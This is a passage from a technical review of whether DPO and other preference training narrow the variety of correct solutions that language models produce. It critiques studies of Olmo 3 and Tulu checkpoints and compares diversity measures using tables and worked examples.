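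Wu and colleagues took the problems that a later model solved with greedy decoding but the first-round model did not, and gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. They conclude that training mostly helps the model select correct answers it could already produce. That seems right, although a model that succeeds on only 5% of attempts at a problem has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. The test also can't detect losses, because it leaves out problems that the first-round model could solve and the later one could not.

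They looked for such losses by training on GSM8K and testing on MATH algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Repeated DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels, and they infer that the model had improved on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. The wider gap doesn't establish this, because the measure divides the difference in accuracy between the two levels by accuracy on the easiest, so it can grow without any loss on the hardest. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stays at 5% on the hardest, the gap widens from 0.875 to 0.90.

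### Studies that did not measure variety

Some results that sound like evidence of lost variety do not measure variety. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch with β = 0.1, using right and wrong solutions it had written to GSM8K problems. Accuracy on 350 test problems rose from 83.1% to 86.6%, a gain of 12 problems.

Nikazad and Ramanujan also asked the model to check its answers. It recognised 40 of its 59 wrong answers as wrong before training (67.8%), but only 21 of 47 afterwards (44.7%). They suggest that DPO may have made the model more confident by reducing the variety of its outputs, but their four measures cover accuracy and the quality of the checking, not variety. The drop may also have occurred because the errors that remain after training are harder to spot. The experiment therefore doesn't favour any of the three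 answers.

A model can also get better at choosing strategies without producing more varied solutions to each problem. Mohsin and colleagues trained models to pick the best of eight strategies for each problem, which improved results on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6.6 points. A model that does this well may use all eight strategies across a test but only one on any given problem, so its proportions among the correct solutions to each problem would be extremely uneven.

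### What a direct test would need

None of these studies ran the slope test, which compares the log-probabilities of many correct traces under the reference and trained models. Wu and colleagues' procedure already produces most of the data needed for it. After the first round, Mistral-7B answered GSM8K problems correctly 62.7% of the time, so 50 samples per problem contain about 31 correct solutions on average. Scoring those solutions under the first-round model and each later model would give a slope for every problem and round.

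Their sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, which narrows the range of probabilities. This makes each slope less precise but does not bias it towards concentration or equalisation.

Researchers could also sort the solutions by method, as Huang and colleagues did, to see whether the odds between methods had shifted while the slope among wordings of each method stayed near 1. They could repeat the measurement with offline pairs, and with pairs in which every method wins equally often, to see how much of any shift comes from how developers choose the pairs.

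## What released models show at each training stage

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training, so outsiders can compare a model immediately before and after DPO. These training runs are larger than most of the experiments in the previous section, but the developers designed them to produce good models, not to isolate causes.

In an early study of this kind, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning with PPO rather than DPO. They compared 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models after SFT and after PPO on summarising text and following instructions. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts and measured how much the outputs differed in wording, meaning and the claims they made. Outputs for the same prompt varied much less after PPO than after SFT. Outputs for different prompts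 also became more alike, but less so.

This finding is compatible with γ = 1, because a learned reward model gives different summaries different scores. Kirk and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.05 for summarisation. With that weight, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of one summary over another by 7.4 at the optimum. The study shows that training on preferences can reduce variety, but it doesn't show what happens among answers that earn the same reward.

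*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* refines the finding by separating variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. The two can differ because a few early choices may determine the method. Suppose a model picks evenly among three methods and then writes each one in a single fixed way. Over a 200-token solution, its next-token entropy averages only about 0.005, yet two of its solutions use different methods two thirds of the time. The fall in next-token entropy during online DPO, described in the previous section, therefore doesn't show how many methods the model lost.

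### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and creative writing. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

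They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Their main measure, which Wu and colleagues also used, is the average difference in meaning between pairs of outputs. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
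| RL-Zero | | | 93% |

DPO removed about a tenth of Think's remaining diversity but more than a third of Instruct's. The effect of SFT also depended on the data. Think's SFT data came from two teacher models, and training on it removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used answers from a wider range of sources, which restored much of the lost diversity.

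Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at the DPO stage to Think having already collapsed. They say the chosen and rejected answers were then both close to the model's most typical output, which made the gradients small. The DPO loss doesn't work this way at the start of training, when it gives every pair the same weight regardless of how varied the model's outputs are. The answers came largely from other models, so they need not resemble Olmo's typical output. The two versions also used different preference data, which may explain much of the gap.

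The 93% result for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears, because these models learned little on several tasks. The base model got 56% of GSM8K problems right, and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%. One of them improved on HumanEval from 18% of samples correct to about 66%. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's, with an average dissimilarity of 0.071 compared with 0.123.

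### Errors removed or correct answers narrowed

Karouzos and colleagues measure genuine narrowing by the part of the fall that also appears among correct outputs alone. They estimate that this part was 83% of the fall on IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements), 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on MBPP, and less than 10% on HumanEval. These shares are rough. On MBPP, where they report 38%, the averages in their appendix give 62% for the final Instruct model and 65% for the final Think model.

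The shares also describe post-training as a whole. The appendix shows the effect of DPO alone by giving the diversity of correct outputs before and after that stage. The last column of the table comes from a test in which the Think models had to answer without reasoning first.

| Diversity of correct outputs, SFT → DPO | Instruct | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.098 → 0.137 | 0.060 → 0.049 | 0.055 → 0.042 |
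| MATH, algebra | 0.110 → 0.067 | 0.051 → 0.053 | 0.058 → 0.050 |
| MATH, geometry | 0.140 → 0.082 | 0.080 → 0.082 | 0.072 → 0.061 |
| MBPP | 0.098 → 0.059 | 0.058 → 0.067 | 0.072 → 0.065 |

The Instruct column is the most relevant to reasoning traces because Instruct has no separate reasoning, so its measured output is the whole solution. The middle column leaves out Think's reasoning and covers only the text after it. With reasoning suppressed, Think's measured output is also the whole solution, but its training did not prepare it to work that way.

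In the Instruct model, correct solutions became about 40% less varied on three of the four tasks and 40% more varied on GSM8K. As in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the average variety could have shifted because it covered different problems before and after DPO. This is less likely on MATH, where Instruct's accuracy fell only slightly during DPO, from 56% to 51% in algebra and from 26% to 23% in geometry. The fall in variety on MATH is therefore fairly good evidence that DPO changed the relative frequencies of correct solutions.

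A loss of variety on a measure based on meaning doesn't establish that γ rose above 1. Making traces equally likely can also cause a large loss, because it favours methods with many wordings. For example, one method might have a single correct trace and another might have nine that differ only in wording. If the two methods start equally common, making all ten traces equally likely (γ = 0) cuts the chance that two correct solutions use different methods from 50% to 18%.

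The gain in the diversity of correct solutions on GSM8K is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO always concentrates them. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO can partly correct a distribution that SFT has narrowed. Reinforcement learning then reduced the diversity of correct solutions from 0.137 to 0.074, removing the gain.

On CRUXEval, which asks what a given program will output, nearly all the loss occurred outside the correct answers. DPO reduced the diversity of all Instruct outputs from 0.218 to 0.068, but that of correct ones only from 0.177 to 0.168. (Correct outputs can score higher than all outputs because the two averages cover different sets of problems.)

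Whether correct programs become more or less varied after DPO also depends on how they are compared. Karouzos and colleagues applied two further measures of diversity to correct programs. One compares vectors from a model trained on code, and the other compares syntax trees, which record a program's structure but not its layout. After DPO, Instruct's correct programs were more alike by the first measure, which fell from 0.167 to 0.113 on HumanEval and from 0.179 to 0.118 on MBPP. They were more varied by the second, which rose from 0.591 to 0.674 on HumanEval and from 0.683 to 0.777 on MBPP.

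### Pass@k before and after DPO

Karouzos and colleagues also report pass@16 for the same checkpoints.

| Pass@16, SFT → DPO | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, algebra | 83.2 → 81.6 | 78.8 → 78.2 |
| MATH, geometry | 61.0 → 54.9 | 59.5 → 61.6 |
| HumanEval | 96.3 → 97.0 | 95.7 → 95.1 |
| MBPP | 54.8 → 53.6 | 53.6 → 52.8 |

Most of the changes are small. The largest is in geometry, where Instruct solved about 29 fewer of the 479 problems after DPO. Its accuracy on single attempts also fell, so it got worse at geometry overall rather than trading variety for reliability. Reinforcement learning later raised pass@16 in geometry to 63.3%, slightly above its level before DPO.

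On MBPP, Instruct shows a faint version of the crossover from the previous section. After DPO, it did slightly better with one attempt (32.9%, up from 32.3%) and with five (47.9%, up from 47.5%), but slightly worse with ten (51.8%, down from 52.1%) and with sixteen, where the gap was only six problems out of 500.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that variety among correct outputs determines how much a model gains from majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among several samples. On MATH algebra, they compare two models, each right about 49% of the time. The one with more varied correct solutions gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. But voting counts only final answers, so if 9 of 16 samples reach the right answer, the vote is correct whether they used one method or nine. The gain depends on how accuracy varies from problem to problem and on how often the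 wrong answers agree, so varied correct solutions may accompany larger gains without causing them.

### How the measure can reverse the verdict

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is of little use if the outputs are bad. They propose "effective semantic diversity", which counts only outputs that meet a quality threshold. In its simplest form, it is the number of valid outputs with different meanings divided by the total number sampled. If a model writes 32 programs, 20 of them run, and those 20 do 12 different things, the score is 12/32, or 0.375.

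The running example shows how much this choice affects the results. The first, third and fourth columns give the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ, but each uses a different rule for which outputs count. In the last three rows, training has removed all the wrong traces.

| | All outputs | Distinct correct traces in 8 samples | Both correct and different | Among correct outputs only |
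|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.88 | 2.01 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| γ = 1 | 0.54 | 2.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| γ = 0 | 0.67 | 2.88 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| γ = 2 | 0.35 | 1.99 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Training that concentrates correct traces at γ = 2 reduces variety by more than half in the first column and by about a third in the last. The number of distinct correct traces hardly changes. In the third column, variety more than doubles because the chance that both outputs are correct rises from 0.25 to 1. All four columns are valid descriptions of the same change, but only the last does not depend on accuracy.

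Shypula and colleagues applied their measure to Tulu 2 and Tulu 3, two families of openly released models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input a function should accept but not what the function should do. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they returned identical outputs on every test input. For 100 creative writing prompts, a language model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

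The table gives the change from the SFT model to the preference-trained model as an effect size, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. Values above about 0.8 are conventionally considered large. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Change from SFT | Code, DPO | Code, RL | Writing, DPO | Writing, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.51* | 3.19 | 1.52 | 5.79 |
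| Effective semantic diversity | 0.39* | 2.49 | 0.96 | 2.76 |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.61 | −4.67 |

The last two rows have opposite signs in every column. Preference training made outputs less varied by the usual kind of measure, as Kirk and colleagues had found, but left variety unchanged or increased it when only good outputs were counted.

Shypula and colleagues then compared only the valid programs, which corresponds to the last column of the running example, and the result reversed again. Preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models did, with an effect size of −1.31 for DPO and reinforcement learning combined. The preference-trained models had more distinct valid programs overall only because so many more of their programs ran. The increase in duplicates agrees with the fall in variety among Instruct's correct solutions on most tasks.

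For code, the main result comes more from reinforcement learning than from DPO, whose gain in effective diversity was not significant. But their effects are hard to separate because the Tulu 3 reinforcement learning models had already been trained with DPO. These models showed no significant gain in quality or effective diversity over the DPO models they started from, so much of their improvement over SFT was probably already present after DPO. The Tulu 2 models, which have a DPO version but no matching reinforcement learning version, may have lowered the DPO average.

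The pairwise version of the code score treats a valid program and an invalid one as different, so errors can raise the score. A model whose valid programs all did the same thing would score 0 if all 32 of its programs ran, but about 0.52 if 16 of them failed. A change in this score can therefore reflect a change in the proportion of valid programs. The writing score avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both.

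These tasks also differ from the question about correct reasoning traces because the programs could do anything, so two valid programs could have different meanings. Correct solutions to an ordinary programming problem must all produce the same outputs, so this measure would treat them as one. A model could switch entirely from loops to recursion, or lose every method but one, without changing its score.

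### What the DPO stage trained on

A comparison of checkpoints shows the effect of a whole stage, including its data. That matters for Think, whose preference data the developers describe in their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth as many parameters. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better and did not require the rejected answer to be wrong. Only about 10% of the 200,000 prompts were on mathematics and 12% on programming.

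On an easy problem, both Qwen models may well be right. DPO then trains on a preference between two correct solutions, a case that the examples with a checker excluded. Under Won and colleagues' formula, if Qwen3 32B writes correct trace A ten times as often as the small model does, and both write correct trace B equally often, the optimum at β = 0.5 multiplies the reference model's ratio of A to B by 100. DPO would then favour the features that distinguish the large Qwen model's solutions from the small one's, and Olmo's own common solutions might or might not have them.

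The released checkpoints therefore don't cleanly test any of the three answers, which all concern correct traces that the labels treat alike. The labels used to train these checkpoints favour some correct traces over others. If variety falls during this stage, the cause could be the DPO loss, the use of a single model to write the preferred responses, or the network's shared weights.

*Olmo 3* compares SFT and DPO using the same kind of preferred answers. Further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made the Think model worse, whereas DPO improved it by pairing such answers with the small model's. This shows that the contrast between the two answers matters for performance. Measuring the variety of correct solutions from both the SFT and DPO versions would show how much of the narrowing comes from DPO and how much from the Qwen answers.

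The developers also trained for only one epoch, chose the learning rate and number of pairs by benchmark performance, and found that stopping early was important. A released DPO model is therefore the checkpoint that scored well, which may be far from the optimum that the first answer relies on.

The later reinforcement learning stage uses about 105,000 prompts instead of DPO's 200,000, scores the model's own answers with checkers or a judge, and has no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty lets the model recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. The small recovery in Think is consistent with this, but Instruct lost diversity during the same kind of stage.

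Neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Shypula and colleagues ran the slope test, so their results don't give a value for γ. The Instruct models would be good candidates for the test, because both checkpoints are public and the GSM8K and MATH results point in opposite directions. For Think, researchers could also score correct solutions under the two Qwen models, to see whether the solutions that gained most are those that the larger model scores higher than the smaller one does.
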